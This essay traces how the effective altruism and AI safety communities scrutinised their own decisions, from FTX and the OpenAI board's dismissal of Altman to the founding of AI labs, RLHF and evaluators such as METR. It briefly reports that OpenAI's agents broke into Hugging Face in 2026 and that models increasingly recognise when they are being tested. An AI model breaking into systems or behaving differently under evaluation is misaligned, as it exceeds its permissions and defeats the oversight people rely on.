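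The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the dismissal, and OpenAI published a short summary of its findings in March 2024. The lawyers interviewed dozens of people and read more than 30,000 documents. They attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust between Altman and the directors, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. They concluded that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. OpenAI never published the full report.

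The review's method was much like Mintz's. Each organisation hired a law firm to investigate it and released a brief conclusion without the evidence behind it. Both conclusions were also narrower than the questions outsiders were asking. Mintz concluded that EA leaders had not been party to a crime, when people wanted to know whether they had been careless. The OpenAI review concluded that the directors had been entitled to act as they did, which left open whether they had acted wisely.

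The directors gave their own account two months later. Toner said on a podcast that Altman had withheld information from the board for years, and that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. In The Economist, she and McCauley argued that the episode showed why AI companies can't be trusted to govern themselves. Keach Hagey's *The Optimist* (2025) describes how Sutskever and Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, had gathered the evidence against Altman. Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* (2025) treats the dismissal as a quarrel within a small elite whose decisions affected everyone else. Both books made the directors' reasons easier to understand, though most of the people interviewed for them had a stake in the story.

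### What witnesses said under oath

The sworn evidence came from a lawsuit that Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left in 2018, filed against the company in 2024. In a deposition in October 2025, Sutskever said that he had written the independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying, and that much of the material had come from Murati. Her own deposition, which the court heard in May 2026, concerned safety more directly. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports her testimony that Altman had told her, falsely in her view, that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to bypass the internal board that reviewed models before release. Toner and McCauley also testified about concerns over Altman's truthfulness.

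Altman said in court that he believed he was honest, then changed his answer to a plain yes. When Musk's lawyer put it to him that business associates had repeatedly called him a liar, Altman replied that he had heard people say that, according to Engadget's *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk*.

The jurors and the judge had to determine whether Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had created a charitable trust in their dealings with Musk, broken it and enriched themselves, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). They didn't have to decide whether the directors had been right to dismiss Altman. The dismissal came up because it bore on his honesty. The judge had also made clear that she didn't want a debate about the dangers of AI. On 18 May 2026, after less than two hours' deliberation, the nine jurors found that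 Musk had sued too late, and the judge adopted their advisory verdict. Musk said he would appeal. A separate question about competition law was still open, according to SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI* (2026).

The evidence on whether the trial changed opinions of the old board is indirect, because nobody seems to have polled people before and after. Altman "hardly emerged unscathed", according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026), and Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit* described the allegations against him as largely unresolved. Both comments are about Altman, and the directors appear in this coverage mainly as witnesses.

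The testimony makes the board's stated reason more credible. In 2023 the public had one vague sentence about candour, and by 2026 two of the company's most senior former executives had supported it under oath. Murati's evidence also complicates WilmerHale's finding that safety was not the issue, since a false statement about a safety review is a matter of both honesty and safety. But critics usually faulted the directors for acting abruptly, explaining almost nothing and failing to anticipate how staff and investors would react. Someone who thought in 2023 that the directors had bungled a justified dismissal could still think so after reading the testimony.

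### Whether scrutiny stops at the last visible act

People have examined the last visible decision in each case, to take FTX's money and to dismiss Altman, and also some of the decisions that came before it.

| Decision | When | Who examined it | What came of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving Bankman-Fried a seat on CEA's board | About 2016–19 | Forum writers | A footnote in MacAskill's reflections of 2024 |
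| Responding to complaints from Alameda staff | 2018–19 | Reporters, and reportedly CEA itself | Conflicting accounts, no public findings |
| Sharing trustees with the FTX Foundation | 2022 | Charity Commission | Criticism of procedures, no misconduct |
| Spending FTX money before it arrived | 2022 | Robinson | An admission and new rules |
| Accepting FTX's grants | 2022 | Mintz, the Commission, the bankruptcy administrators | No evidence that EV knew of the fraud; repayment |
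| Turning OpenAI towards profit | 2017 onwards | Musk's lawyers, judge and jury | Claims out of time |
| Leaving three OpenAI board seats empty | 2023 | Reporters | No formal finding |
| Dismissing Altman | November 2023 | WilmerHale, authors, witnesses under oath | Within the board's discretion, but not required |

Several of the earlier decisions did receive attention. Reporters went back to 2018 to find out who had been warned about Bankman-Fried and what they had done about it. Musk's lawyers went back to Brockman's journal entry from November 2017. According to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*, Brockman conceded in it that the company couldn't credibly claim a commitment to being a non-profit if it was about to become another kind of corporation. In both stories, people worked backwards from the visible event as far as they had a person to follow or a claim to pursue.

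Formal inquiries looked back the least far, partly because the law limits how old a claim can be. EV repaid what it had received in the year of FTX's collapse and kept the older gifts. Musk told the court that he could hardly have sued over a theft he only suspected, but the jury found that he had waited too long. OpenAI's change of corporate form took years and had no obvious starting date, and the time limit for suing over such a change can expire before anyone is sure that a decision has been made.

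Reliance on a few donors received less attention than any of the items in the table. By the end of 2016, 80,000 Hours had raised about £1 million since its founding, more than a tenth of it from Bankman-Fried, who was then a salaried trader. According to the post calling for an investigation, the charity was right to take the money but should have been more open about it later. By 2022 EV was counting on millions more from FTX, and some of its projects had spent grants that FTX had promised but not yet paid. Robinson calls this embarrassing and describes the rules that now prevent it. His review covered only EV's own accounts, however, and nobody held a comparable review of why so much of the field depended on two sources of money, FTX and Open Philanthropy. That arrangement arose without anyone deciding on it, as each organisation accepted the grants it was offered. After FTX collapsed,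 the field depended even more on Open Philanthropy.

Unfilled seats on OpenAI's board made Altman's dismissal possible. Three directors (Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Will Hurd) left during 2023, and the remaining six couldn't agree on replacements. Four votes were enough to dismiss Altman from a board of six, but a board of nine would have required five. Sutskever testified that he had considered proposing Altman's removal for at least a year, and had waited until most of the directors were not obviously friendly with Altman. Critics have focused far more on the four directors who voted for the dismissal than on the months in which the board failed to recruit anyone.

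Whether a full board would have done better depends on who would have filled the empty seats, which nobody knows. Three more directors might have insisted on a slower process, or handled the staff and Microsoft with more skill. They might also have been Altman's friends, in which case he would have stayed and the complaints about him might never have come out. This uncertainty is one reason the vacancies make a poor subject for a book.

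People sometimes looked most closely at decisions that offered less to learn than others did. Robinson doubts that even EV's improved donor checks would have uncovered the FTX fraud, because they rely mainly on existing legal cases and reports of misconduct, and finding it would have taken at least an expert audit. Bensinger points out that many people with a direct financial interest in spotting the fraud also missed it. So a charity that accepted FTX money in early 2022 may have made a reasonable decision that turned out terribly.

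The complaints from Alameda are different because some people in the community did hear them. One reader of Bensinger's post thought failing to speak up about Bankman-Fried's early conduct was probably a far less damaging mistake than others that people had alleged, but more clearly wrong at the time. If that's right, reviewers interested in the community's judgment should spend more time on 2018 than on 2022. The Commission, the bankruptcy administrators and the courts had other purposes and concentrated on the money.

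### How much attention the two cases received

No one has published a count of the articles and forum posts on each decision, but a survey by Moss and colleagues gives a rough measure. Of the 304 people who gave reasons for being dissatisfied with effective altruism, 13 per cent said FTX was a very important reason and 4 per cent said OpenAI was. Fewer than 1 per cent named Wytham Abbey, the manor house near Oxford that EV had acquired as a conference venue and that newspapers had mocked as a castle. The survey took place a year after FTX collapsed and within weeks of Altman's dismissal, so recency alone doesn't explain why more people named FTX than OpenAI. More people named the choice of causes (22 per cent) or the leadership (20 per cent) than FTX.

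When EV announced its repayment to FTX, it also announced that it would break itself up, making CEA, 80,000 Hours and its other projects independent. EV's projects had a combined budget of more than $100 million, so this was one of the largest reorganisations the movement had attempted. On the Effective Altruism Forum, CEA's post about leaving EV has 73 points, and the one from 80,000 Hours has 74. Kagan's short post about resigning from the board has 357, and the news that the Charity Commission had finished its inquiry has 250. Points reflect approval as well as interest, and readers have little reason to vote for an administrative announcement. But the scores suggest that people paid far more attention to the argument over who was to blame for FTX than to the largest structural change that followed it.

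The blogger Scott Alexander has complained that these two cases get too much attention, and among journalists they probably do. One reader of Bensinger's post searched for news about effective altruism in 2024 and judged about 90 per cent of the articles negative and none positive, though he gave no details of his method. By contrast, according to a comment on *How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?*, a Rethink Priorities survey of the general public found 233 people who had come across effective altruism. Only 18 of them mentioned FTX or Bankman-Fried, even indirectly, when asked what the term meant or where they had met it. The question didn't prompt them to think of FTX, so others may have known about the connection without mentioning it.

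## Founding and backing AI companies: decisions examined late

People who worried about AI risk helped start three of the world's leading AI companies: DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. These decisions probably changed the world far more than the FTX ties did, yet for years hardly anyone in the AI safety community criticised them in public. The fullest account of the delay is Richard Ngo's *What just happened?* (2026), a long LessWrong post with an even longer argument in the comments. Ngo worked at DeepMind from 2018 to 2020, joined OpenAI in 2021 and has since left, so he is well informed. He is also partisan, because he regrets parts of his own conduct and wants other researchers to break with the mainstream of the field.

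### The community's part in three companies

Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's founders, was an early member of LessWrong who had given talks on the dangers of general AI. Yudkowsky introduced the founders to Peter Thiel, who made the first major investment in the company. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and later a large donor to AI safety, bought about 1 per cent of the company. Ngo recalls that by 2018 Legg had recently started two teams inside DeepMind. One did safety research, and the other, which some colleagues nicknamed the "danger team", tried to build general AI.

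Altman and Musk founded OpenAI partly because they distrusted DeepMind, which Google had bought. Several safety researchers joined, including Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano. Amodei argued that safety research needed language models strong enough to hold a real conversation about human values, and he led the effort to train GPT-3 on 10,000 of the best chips then available. Ngo understands that Christiano opposed this strategy inside the company and that another safety researcher, Geoffrey Irving, supported it. Irving moved to DeepMind in 2019, when it was giving little attention to language models. Sebastian Mallaby, in his book *The Infinity Machine*, credits Irving with turning DeepMind toward them. Irving then helped start Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model, and led the work on Sparrow, a chat assistant.

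In 2021 Amodei, his sister Daniela and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic, saying they would put safety first. Tallinn and Moskovitz invested early, Bankman-Fried's companies followed in 2022, and 80,000 Hours recommended jobs there. By the end of 2022 all three companies had a chat assistant, and people who had entered the field to make AI safe had helped build each one.

### The grant of 2017

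Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million over three years, and Holden Karnofsky, its head at the time, joined OpenAI's board. Its published explanation said that supporting OpenAI would probably be useful in itself, but that the case for the grant "hinges on the benefits we anticipate from our partnership". It also disclosed that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano were Open Philanthropy's technical advisers, that both lived in the same house as Karnofsky, and that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei. Because all this was public, anyone could have questioned the grant from the start.

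The grant was worth $10 million a year, nearly a third of what OpenAI spent in 2017. Cloud computing cost the company $7.9 million that year, a quarter of its expenses, so its total spending was roughly $32 million.

The grant drew sustained criticism only in 2024, after the board had failed to keep Altman out and several well-known safety researchers had left. Critics on LessWrong said that the board seat had achieved little, that Open Philanthropy's support had given OpenAI a reputation for safety it didn't deserve, and that the money had probably brought dangerous AI closer. One thought the grant had been so plainly bad from the start that it should count against everyone who approved it.

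Defenders replied that Open Philanthropy wanted influence over OpenAI and had never aimed to speed it up. They added that when the board dismissed Altman, prediction markets gave him a fair chance of staying out. Had he stayed out, many of the same critics would presumably have said the board seat was well worth the grant. This second point is a good answer to anyone who infers from Altman's return that the grant was foolish. It doesn't answer the objection that Open Philanthropy lent its reputation to a company trying to build general AI, which doesn't depend on what happened to Altman.

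One participant was surprised that people said so little about how the safety community had managed its OpenAI board seat after getting it. Karnofsky left the board in 2021 because his wife had co-founded a competitor, Helen Toner replaced him, and by the end of 2023 the safety-minded directors had lost their influence on the board. Unlike making the grant, keeping that influence involved many smaller decisions over six years, and few people have examined them. Another participant thought that the many safety-minded people who had worked on capabilities at OpenAI for years had contributed far more to the company than the $30 million grant had.

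### The critics who came early

The blogger Scott Alexander objected to OpenAI in December 2015, the month its founders announced it. He feared that their plan to share their technology widely would put dangerous AI in everyone's hands and remove any lead that careful developers might have. Ben Hoffman, another blogger, argued in 2017 that OpenAI made humanity less safe, and that Open Philanthropy had paid a surprisingly high price for its board seat. In 2020 the researcher Adam Shimi asked on LessWrong whether OpenAI's work might unintentionally increase the danger. None of the three worked at an AI company. Ngo found very few other public discussions of the subject from before ChatGPT.

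Ngo recommends reading the comments under Hoffman's and Shimi's posts to see how strong the resistance was. When he returned to Shimi's post, he found that he had strong-downvoted it himself. (LessWrong lets established members cast a strong vote that counts for several ordinary ones.) He thinks he did it because he was "scared of the alignment community alienating OpenAI", and he is horrified at how sycophantic he was. This is only one vote, remembered years later, but it is unusually direct evidence because Ngo gains nothing by admitting it.

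Hoffman's criticism had little more effect in the long run. Ngo says that a disproportionate number of the people he most respects paid attention to Hoffman, but that the wider community largely didn't. Alexander had a large readership, but his objection didn't deter Open Philanthropy fifteen months later.

Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, published a partial defence of the company in August 2022. He accepted that most of its researchers worked on capabilities and that most hadn't joined to reduce the risk of extinction, but he disputed several harsher beliefs about the company, including that its leaders didn't care about the risk. Some public argument about OpenAI was therefore already under way three months before ChatGPT appeared.

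### The dispute over RLHF

In RLHF, people compare pairs of a model's outputs and say which they prefer. A second model learns to predict their preferences, and the first model learns to produce outputs that the second rates highly. Christiano, Amodei and their colleagues published the method in 2017 after using it to teach a simulated figure to do backflips. Christiano saw it as a first step towards scalable oversight, which means supervising AI on tasks too hard for people to judge unaided. OpenAI then applied it to language models in a series of papers leading to InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions. It also used the method in ChatGPT, which drew many billions of dollars into AI.

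Christiano published a retrospective on RLHF in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT appeared. He is one of very few people in this history to have reviewed their own decision in public. Ngo gives him some credit for this, but finds the review defensive and says its original version didn't mention ChatGPT.

Christiano later argued that ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had trained it on examples of good conversations, without RLHF. Oliver Habryka replied with reasons to doubt this, which Ngo endorses. Ngo adds that, in a result OpenAI published in 2022, people preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) to those of a model with 175 billion. Ngo takes the larger model to be one already trained on examples, which would make the result strong evidence against Christiano's argument. But OpenAI's paper describes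 the larger model simply as GPT-3, which had no such training. The result therefore shows that InstructGPT's training as a whole greatly improved its answers, but it is little evidence of how much of the gain came from RLHF.

Beth Barnes, who founded METR, raised a different problem with the same result. OpenAI had trained the small model to please the people who then judged it, so the comparison probably overstates how good that model is. Ngo first wrote that this didn't change his point much. When questioned in the comments, he conceded that it could bring the figure "a long way down".

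Christiano's other main argument concerns overhangs. If developers leave an easy improvement unused for years while chips become more plentiful, AI gets much better all at once when somebody uses it, and nobody has time to adjust. Using the improvement early brings powerful AI sooner, but progress is slower once AI becomes dangerous. On this view, RLHF and early spending on large models used up an overhang that would otherwise have grown.

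Ngo thinks this reasoning can excuse speeding up any ingredient of AI, because a researcher can always assume that some other ingredient, such as the supply of chips, will limit the pace later. Meanwhile, other people from the safety community have found reasons to speed up those other ingredients, for example by investing in chip production or making it easier for AI researchers to get American visas. Ngo adds that many safety researchers now take seriously the possibility that AI systems will improve their own software very rapidly without more hardware, in which case the supply of chips wouldn't slow progress.

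One commenter replied that Ngo had misread the argument, which is that powerful AI will come sooner but the dangerous stage will last longer. That could be true even if AI improves its own software, because it would have fewer chips to run on. The reply is sound, but it doesn't settle how much extra time near the dangerous stage would make up for the years lost beforehand, and nobody in the exchange put figures on this. Some people sympathetic to Christiano have changed their minds. Sam Marks, who leads the scalable oversight team at Anthropic and says he would have made many of the same choices as Christiano, called the overhang arguments "bad or half-baked in retrospect".

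Marks defends RLHF as research that was needed to test more ambitious methods. One of these is debate, in which AI systems argue against each other and a person judges. If debate seemed to work, researchers who hadn't first tried RLHF couldn't tell whether the debate itself or just the human judgments had helped. Ngo answers that the ambitious methods more or less never arrived, and that companies instead handed more and more of the judging to AI.

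The most telling evidence on whether RLHF looked like a mistake at the time was one commenter's recollection that Yudkowsky, the field's best-known pessimist, had praised some of this research. Another commenter established that the praise was for a later paper, which applied RLHF to summaries, and that Yudkowsky had liked its measurements of how far the method can be pushed before it breaks down. Ngo said this moved him a little away from thinking that RLHF had predictably gone wrong and towards thinking that it was "a reasonable bet at the time" that looks bad in hindsight.

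### Why almost nobody objected

Ngo blames a style of argument and a fear of criticising powerful people, and he calls the combination "pragmatic alignment". Researchers justified their projects by the good results they expected compared with what would happen otherwise. They argued that somebody else would build the system if they didn't, or that they needed stronger models to study safety. Any of these claims might be true, but nobody could check them, so anyone who wanted a job at an AI company could always find a claim that supported taking it.

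ChatGPT is his clearest example. He doesn't remember exactly how its developers justified the release on safety grounds, but he expects they thought someone else would do it if they didn't. The most likely candidates were DeepMind and Anthropic, where researchers with the same worries were building the same kind of product and could have given the same excuse. Even a precursor of ChatGPT that could browse the web had a safety rationale, which was that being able to look things up might make a model more honest.

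Ngo thinks few people challenged such arguments because the community taught its members to assume good faith, and because they avoided thinking badly of powerful people. He gives himself as an example. Altman told him that faster progress towards general AI would reduce the overhang of unused chips. Ngo believed this until he heard that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would have made the supposed overhang larger.

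Commenters offered less damning explanations. One thought honest disagreement about poorly understood questions explains more of the history than self-deception does. Another pointed out that much of the community began as technology enthusiasts who hoped superintelligence would cure death, and that they still react to a new model with more excitement than dread. A third thought that, because nobody is in charge, junior people copy whatever the most respected researchers are doing without understanding the reasons.

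Company practices explain some of the silence without any theory about the psychology of altruists. A former member of DeepMind's communications and policy staff recalls that researchers asked about extinction were expected to reply that such alarm came from science fiction and that DeepMind's AI would be safe by design. Changing this took months of lobbying inside the company. OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to disparage it, and the public learned of this only in 2024.

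Outsiders also could not see all the criticism. A researcher who worked at OpenAI commented under Ngo's post that he had told colleagues at the time that the safety case for the web-browsing model was obviously weak, and that he had argued against the claims about chips too. Because the objections stayed inside the company, nobody can now look up who was right.

Ambition doesn't explain everyone's choices. One commenter noted that Christiano and Hilton both left OpenAI for a small group doing theoretical research. Ngo replied that several years at such a company bring most of the benefits, so leaving afterwards isn't strong evidence against his explanation. That may be true, but an explanation that fits both staying and leaving is hard to test. Ngo is most convincing about fear, where he can report his own behaviour, and least convincing when he infers other people's motives.

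### Whether founding the companies was a mistake

Ngo accuses alignment researchers of promising to advance safety faster than capabilities and then doing the reverse, and he doesn't trust people who tend to bring about the opposite of their goals. He does not claim to know that speeding up AI has been bad for the world. A reader objected that if the harm is supposed to discredit the field, its size must matter. Ngo said he didn't feel able to show that, on a fair accounting, the net effect was negative, because the answer depends on counterfactuals that nobody can reliably evaluate.

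So he judges how people reasoned instead of what resulted, which guards against outcome bias. But most of the reasoning took place in private, and he reconstructed it knowing the outcome. He made at least one mistake that way. He wrote that Amodei was unwilling to hold back even a paper on how models improve with size, then withdrew the claim when commenters showed that OpenAI had held it back for about six months. Mallaby made another when he named Christiano among those who favoured the aggressive scaling at OpenAI.

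People who think Anthropic has been good for the world say that another company would otherwise have taken its place at the frontier, done less safety research and cared less about losing control of AI. Anthropic's leaders might also support a pause that a rival would oppose. A commenter on Ngo's post made the broader case that AI "will be built by people who build AI", so it's better if those people fear it. If the community had stayed out, Google, Facebook and university researchers would have kept working on AI, but more slowly. No heads of AI companies would have spoken about extinction, and anyone who warned a senator about it would have looked like a crank.

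Others doubt that the community had a better option. They argue that improving AI was always easier than making it safe, and that any successful warning about powerful AI was bound to tempt some people who heard it to build it. One commenter estimated that the safety community sped up AI by two to four years in total at most, but he gave no calculation.

Marks, who offered the most careful defence, accepts that alignment research made AI more profitable but doesn't think the harm obviously outweighed the benefit. Current models could cause a lot of havoc but mostly don't, they write out rough versions of their reasoning in ordinary language, and they can help with work that is hard to score. He thinks the choice to build AI from language models probably contributed to all three, and that safety researchers influenced that choice. Ngo agrees that much has gone better than people expected but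 attributes most of it to luck.

Part of the disagreement is over what to compare the founding of Anthropic with. One commenter thought it very uncertain whether the founders made the world worse, but plausible that they failed at their stated aim of putting safety ahead of capabilities. Anthropic drew in people who might otherwise have done safety research, and he guessed that about 90 per cent of its staff work on capabilities. Another commenter thought it unfair to measure the founders against the best they could have done for one goal while ignoring their other goals. By the same reasoning, effective altruists who chose to work on AI would have harmed farm animals. The founding may therefore seem a success when compared with the company that would otherwise have taken Anthropic's place, but a failure when compared with a few hundred more safety researchers.

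### What finally brought scrutiny

Each of these decisions received close attention only after something visible followed from it.

| Decision | Critics at the time | What brought wider scrutiny | Approximate wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping DeepMind to start (2010 on) | Hardly any | Books about the AI race | Over ten years |
| Founding OpenAI (2015) | Alexander, later Hoffman and Shimi | ChatGPT, then Altman's dismissal | Seven years |
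| Grant to OpenAI (2017) | Hoffman | Altman's return and the departures of 2024 | Seven years |
| Developing RLHF (2017) | None that Ngo names | ChatGPT | Five to six years |
| Founding Anthropic (2021) | None that Ngo names | Its growth into a leading competitor | Two to five years |

ChatGPT had the broadest effect, because it made the speed of AI progress widely obvious and gave people a reason to ask who was responsible. Altman's dismissal ended the community's friendly relations with OpenAI, so people no longer had a relationship to protect by keeping quiet.

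In Anthropic's case the change was gradual, which may explain why criticism built up slowly. In March 2023 the company said it generally didn't publish capabilities research because it didn't want to speed up AI progress. A month later TechCrunch reported on an investor document in which Anthropic planned a model ten times as capable as the strongest then available, at a cost of about $1 billion. Some people in the safety community felt misled, and the complaints grew as Anthropic released models that were ahead of its rivals' in some respects.

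The events of 2026 probably made the argument more urgent but did not start it. In July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, and one commenter on Ngo's post cited this as the kind of incident that makes chief executives and politicians take notice. Ngo does not mention it in the history itself. He notes that Mallaby and the journalist Karen Hao, both outsiders to the subject, concluded that arguments about safety had helped drive the race. He thinks both overstate the point, but their books made it harder for the community to treat the question as an internal matter.

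Nobody has measured whether criticising Anthropic is still riskier for the critic than criticising OpenAI, but there are reasons to expect it. Moskovitz, whose fortune pays for most AI safety grants, has invested in Anthropic, and Karnofsky now works there. Before Open Philanthropy changed its name, Habryka guessed that it no longer minded criticism of OpenAI. He thought it slightly risky to tell Anthropic that it was harming the world and should stop, and safer to mix criticism with praise. He called this speculation, and his own organisation had lost Open Philanthropy's support. Critics may soon have more money at stake, because Anthropic's staff and founders could become very large donors. A commenter on Ngo's post asked who would receive the money if Anthropic gave away $5 billion the following year, and expected it to go to people who had stayed on good terms with the company.

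The risk of criticising AI companies also depends on who is speaking. Habryka says that among the people around him, having worked at an AI company damages a person's reputation, while others report that company researchers are the most sought-after speakers in the field. Ngo can be blunt because he has savings from OpenAI and doesn't depend on grants. When he criticised Anthropic at length, Marks answered him courteously, conceded several points and advised people who want to improve the world not to spend their careers helping a favourite AI company get ahead. A young researcher who needs a grant, or hopes for a job at Anthropic, would take a bigger risk by writing the same post.

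## Successes that few people notice, including decisions to hold back

Critics of the AI companies could work backwards from the release of ChatGPT, but a prevented disaster leaves no such event. Researchers who study factories and elections have found that people get little credit for prevention there too.

### Why prevention earns little credit

*Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) takes its title from a remark by an engineer at a car company. Repenning and Sterman had spent a decade on more than a dozen case studies, in industries from semiconductors to oil, to learn why programmes to improve production usually fail even when the methods work. Their explanation starts with a manager whose factory is missing its targets. The manager can make people work harder or have them improve the process, for instance by maintaining the machines.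 Maintenance takes time away from production now, and the benefits come months later. Skipping it raises output at once, and because the machines run well for a while, the harm arrives late and looks like a new problem.

Managers then draw the wrong lesson. Suppose a plant needs six more hours of productive work a week from each employee, and the manager applies pressure. The employees find two hours by cutting breaks and four by dropping maintenance and training. The manager sees only the rise in output and concludes that the staff had been slacking for six hours a week. When the machines break down, the firm promotes the people who fix them. One project leader admitted to being promoted this way. Over time such people fill the senior posts and favour others like themselves.

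Repenning and Sterman used interviews, company records and simulations, so they could show how the trap works but not how common it is. They also found exceptions, in which managers deliberately used the time saved by improvements to make further improvements.

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, measured a similar pattern in American politics by combining the results of the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with federal spending and disaster damage in each county. The government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on disaster relief, nearly 16 times the $195 million it spent on preparing for disasters. Yet Healy and Malhotra estimated that an extra dollar of preparation reduced damage by $7.37 within a single election cycle, and by about $15 once they counted later years and allowed for interest and depreciation.

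When disaster relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points there, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000 of relief. Spending on disaster preparation had no detectable effect on the vote.

Healy and Malhotra tested several explanations for why the projects won no votes. If voters merely failed to connect a project with the president who began it, projects started and finished within one term should have won votes, but they didn't. Large projects did no better than small ones. Who received the money did matter. Payments to individuals, such as farmers who had lost their crops, won votes, while relief for whole communities, such as clearing debris, won none. People seem to give credit for benefits they receive personally, just as they complain about losses they know they have suffered. AI safety work resembles community relief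 in this respect, because its benefits are spread thinly over everyone.

The study had no measure of press coverage, so it couldn't test whether voters had heard of the projects. That gap matters because Gilens, Mendelberg and Short argue in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (2024) that voters do value prevention. They surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and ran a second survey in 2023. Sixty-nine per cent preferred prevention to relief and 20 per cent preferred relief, according to Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026). Most wanted more spending on prevention even when it meant higher taxes. Ballot measures on prevention were as likely to pass as others.

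The sample wasn't random, and it is easier to favour prevention when a survey asks about it than to notice it before an election. But the two findings are compatible. Gilens and colleagues suspect that voters hear less about prevention because relief follows an event in the news. They cite evidence that state legislators wrongly believe their constituents care more about relief, and officials who believe that may not publicise what they have prevented. Hartmann tested another explanation in rural Malawi. In *Do Voters Prefer Relief Over Preparedness?*, he suggests that voters value preparation that works as much as relief that works, but expect preparation to fail more often.

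Both explanations fit AI safety. Few outsiders hear about the work, and those who do have reason to doubt that it prevents anything. These doubts are harder to answer than doubts about flood preparation. Floods recur, so Healy and Malhotra could estimate how much preparation had saved, but nobody can make the same estimate for an AI catastrophe that has never happened.

### Scott Alexander's list

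Less than two weeks after Altman's dismissal, Scott Alexander complained in *In Continued Defense Of Effective Altruism* (2023) that his movement had the same problem. He wrote that people who agreed on nothing else agreed that the only things effective altruists had ever done were endorse Bankman-Fried and bungle a boardroom coup. He thought this was inevitable for a movement devoted to causes that most people ignore, because outsiders notice it only when it makes a mistake in something they care about. He weighed the two failures against about 200,000 lives saved, mostly from malaria, and many other achievements, including eleven in AI.

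He counted an achievement if effective altruists had funded it or done the work, and he admitted to lumping them together with rationalists and people who fear AI. Those rules are generous, since funding something doesn't show that it wouldn't have happened otherwise. Some items on the list have also held up better than others. Two of the eleven AI items, both on influence in Washington, share a row in the table here.

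| Alexander's item in 2023 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Developing RLHF | Remains in wide use, and people still dispute whether it did more harm than good |
| Training AI on ratings by other AI, and founding interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) | Both are established. Ngo admires the early interpretability work but thinks Anthropic leaves far too much judging to AI |
| Founding the field of AI safety and winning over famous scientists and executives | The field has kept growing |
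| Helping to persuade OpenAI to give 20 per cent of its resources to alignment | OpenAI reportedly never met the pledge |
| Getting AI companies to commit to tests by ARC Evals | ARC Evals became METR, which still depends on the companies' cooperation |
| Gaining seats on OpenAI's board, and control for one weekend | Control ended when Altman returned |
| Helping to found Anthropic and keeping majority control of it | Anthropic now rivals OpenAI, but how far its trustees control it is unclear |
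| Influencing AI policy in Washington, including President Biden's order on AI | President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 |
| Helping the British government to create its Frontier AI Taskforce | The taskforce is now the AI Security Institute |
| Winning over the public, 70 per cent of whom wanted action on extinction risk | Americans still distrust AI, but more over jobs and electricity than extinction |

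The pledge on computing power was narrower than Alexander's wording. In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years, to a new team working on how to control superintelligent AI. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team had never received close to that share and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Both of the team's leaders had already resigned by the time of the report, and OpenAI had disbanded the team. Fortune's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI has not published figures that would confirm or refute their account.

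The items that collapsed were promises or positions that OpenAI's managers or a new president could take back. Those that lasted are mostly organisations with their own staff. *Have we already lost?* notes that most of the government institutes and company safety teams of 2024 still exist and that many have grown. Its author gives this as a reason for optimism in a series that is otherwise about failed plans. Newspapers have no reason to report such a fact on any particular day.

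Anthropic is the hardest to score. *Have we already lost?* ranks its best models alongside OpenAI's, which few people expected in 2024. Alexander's claim about control depends on a trust that can choose a majority of the company's directors. A commenter in *Habryka's Shortform Feed*, a running thread on LessWrong, objected that Anthropic takes credit for the trust but has not published enough to show that it works, and asked the company to release the trust agreement.

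Eli Lifland, an AI forecaster, raised a more basic objection in the comments on Alexander's essay. He agreed that effective altruists had done some very good things, but didn't think the essay showed that the movement had been good for the world on balance. Surveys suggest that most of its highly engaged members put global catastrophes or the long-term future first, and AI is their most common choice. By those priorities, the essay's items on AI matter more than the bed nets, and those items include RLHF and Anthropic, which may have made the danger from AI worse. Alexander later admitted a mistake, which Lifland said answered part of his criticism.

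### Evaluators, trainers and laws

A stricter test than Alexander's would count something as a success only if it happened, the community caused it and it did some good. METR, Britain's AI Security Institute, the MATS training programme and the new state laws on AI all clearly exist, so whether they count as successes depends on the other two conditions.

The community is clearly responsible for METR, though METR's benefit is less certain. Beth Barnes built it up inside the Alignment Research Center, Christiano's non-profit, when few people elsewhere were testing models for dangerous abilities. A test prevents harm only if a company or a government acts on the result, and METR can't make them. Tests can also give people false reassurance. *Have we already lost?* mentions that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, though its author still thinks that many results hold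 outside the test. In August 2026 METR published an analysis of how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. If one of its earlier tests had led a company to fix such a weakness, there would have been no break-in to analyse, and probably no report.

Some of the best evidence that the community helped create the AI Security Institute comes from the community's critics. Politico accused effective altruists of "largely dominating" Britain's efforts to regulate advanced AI, and Alexander put the accusation on his list of achievements. Critics have reason to exaggerate the community's influence, and a government that wanted to lead the world on AI might have created a similar body anyway. But the institute did recruit from the community, including Geoffrey Irving, whose earlier work on language models at OpenAI and DeepMind the previous section described. In a passage that Ngo quotes, Irving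 explains that technical safety work at AI companies also speeds up AI. He thought the arguments for doing it were often correct but found them "uneasy to live in day to day".

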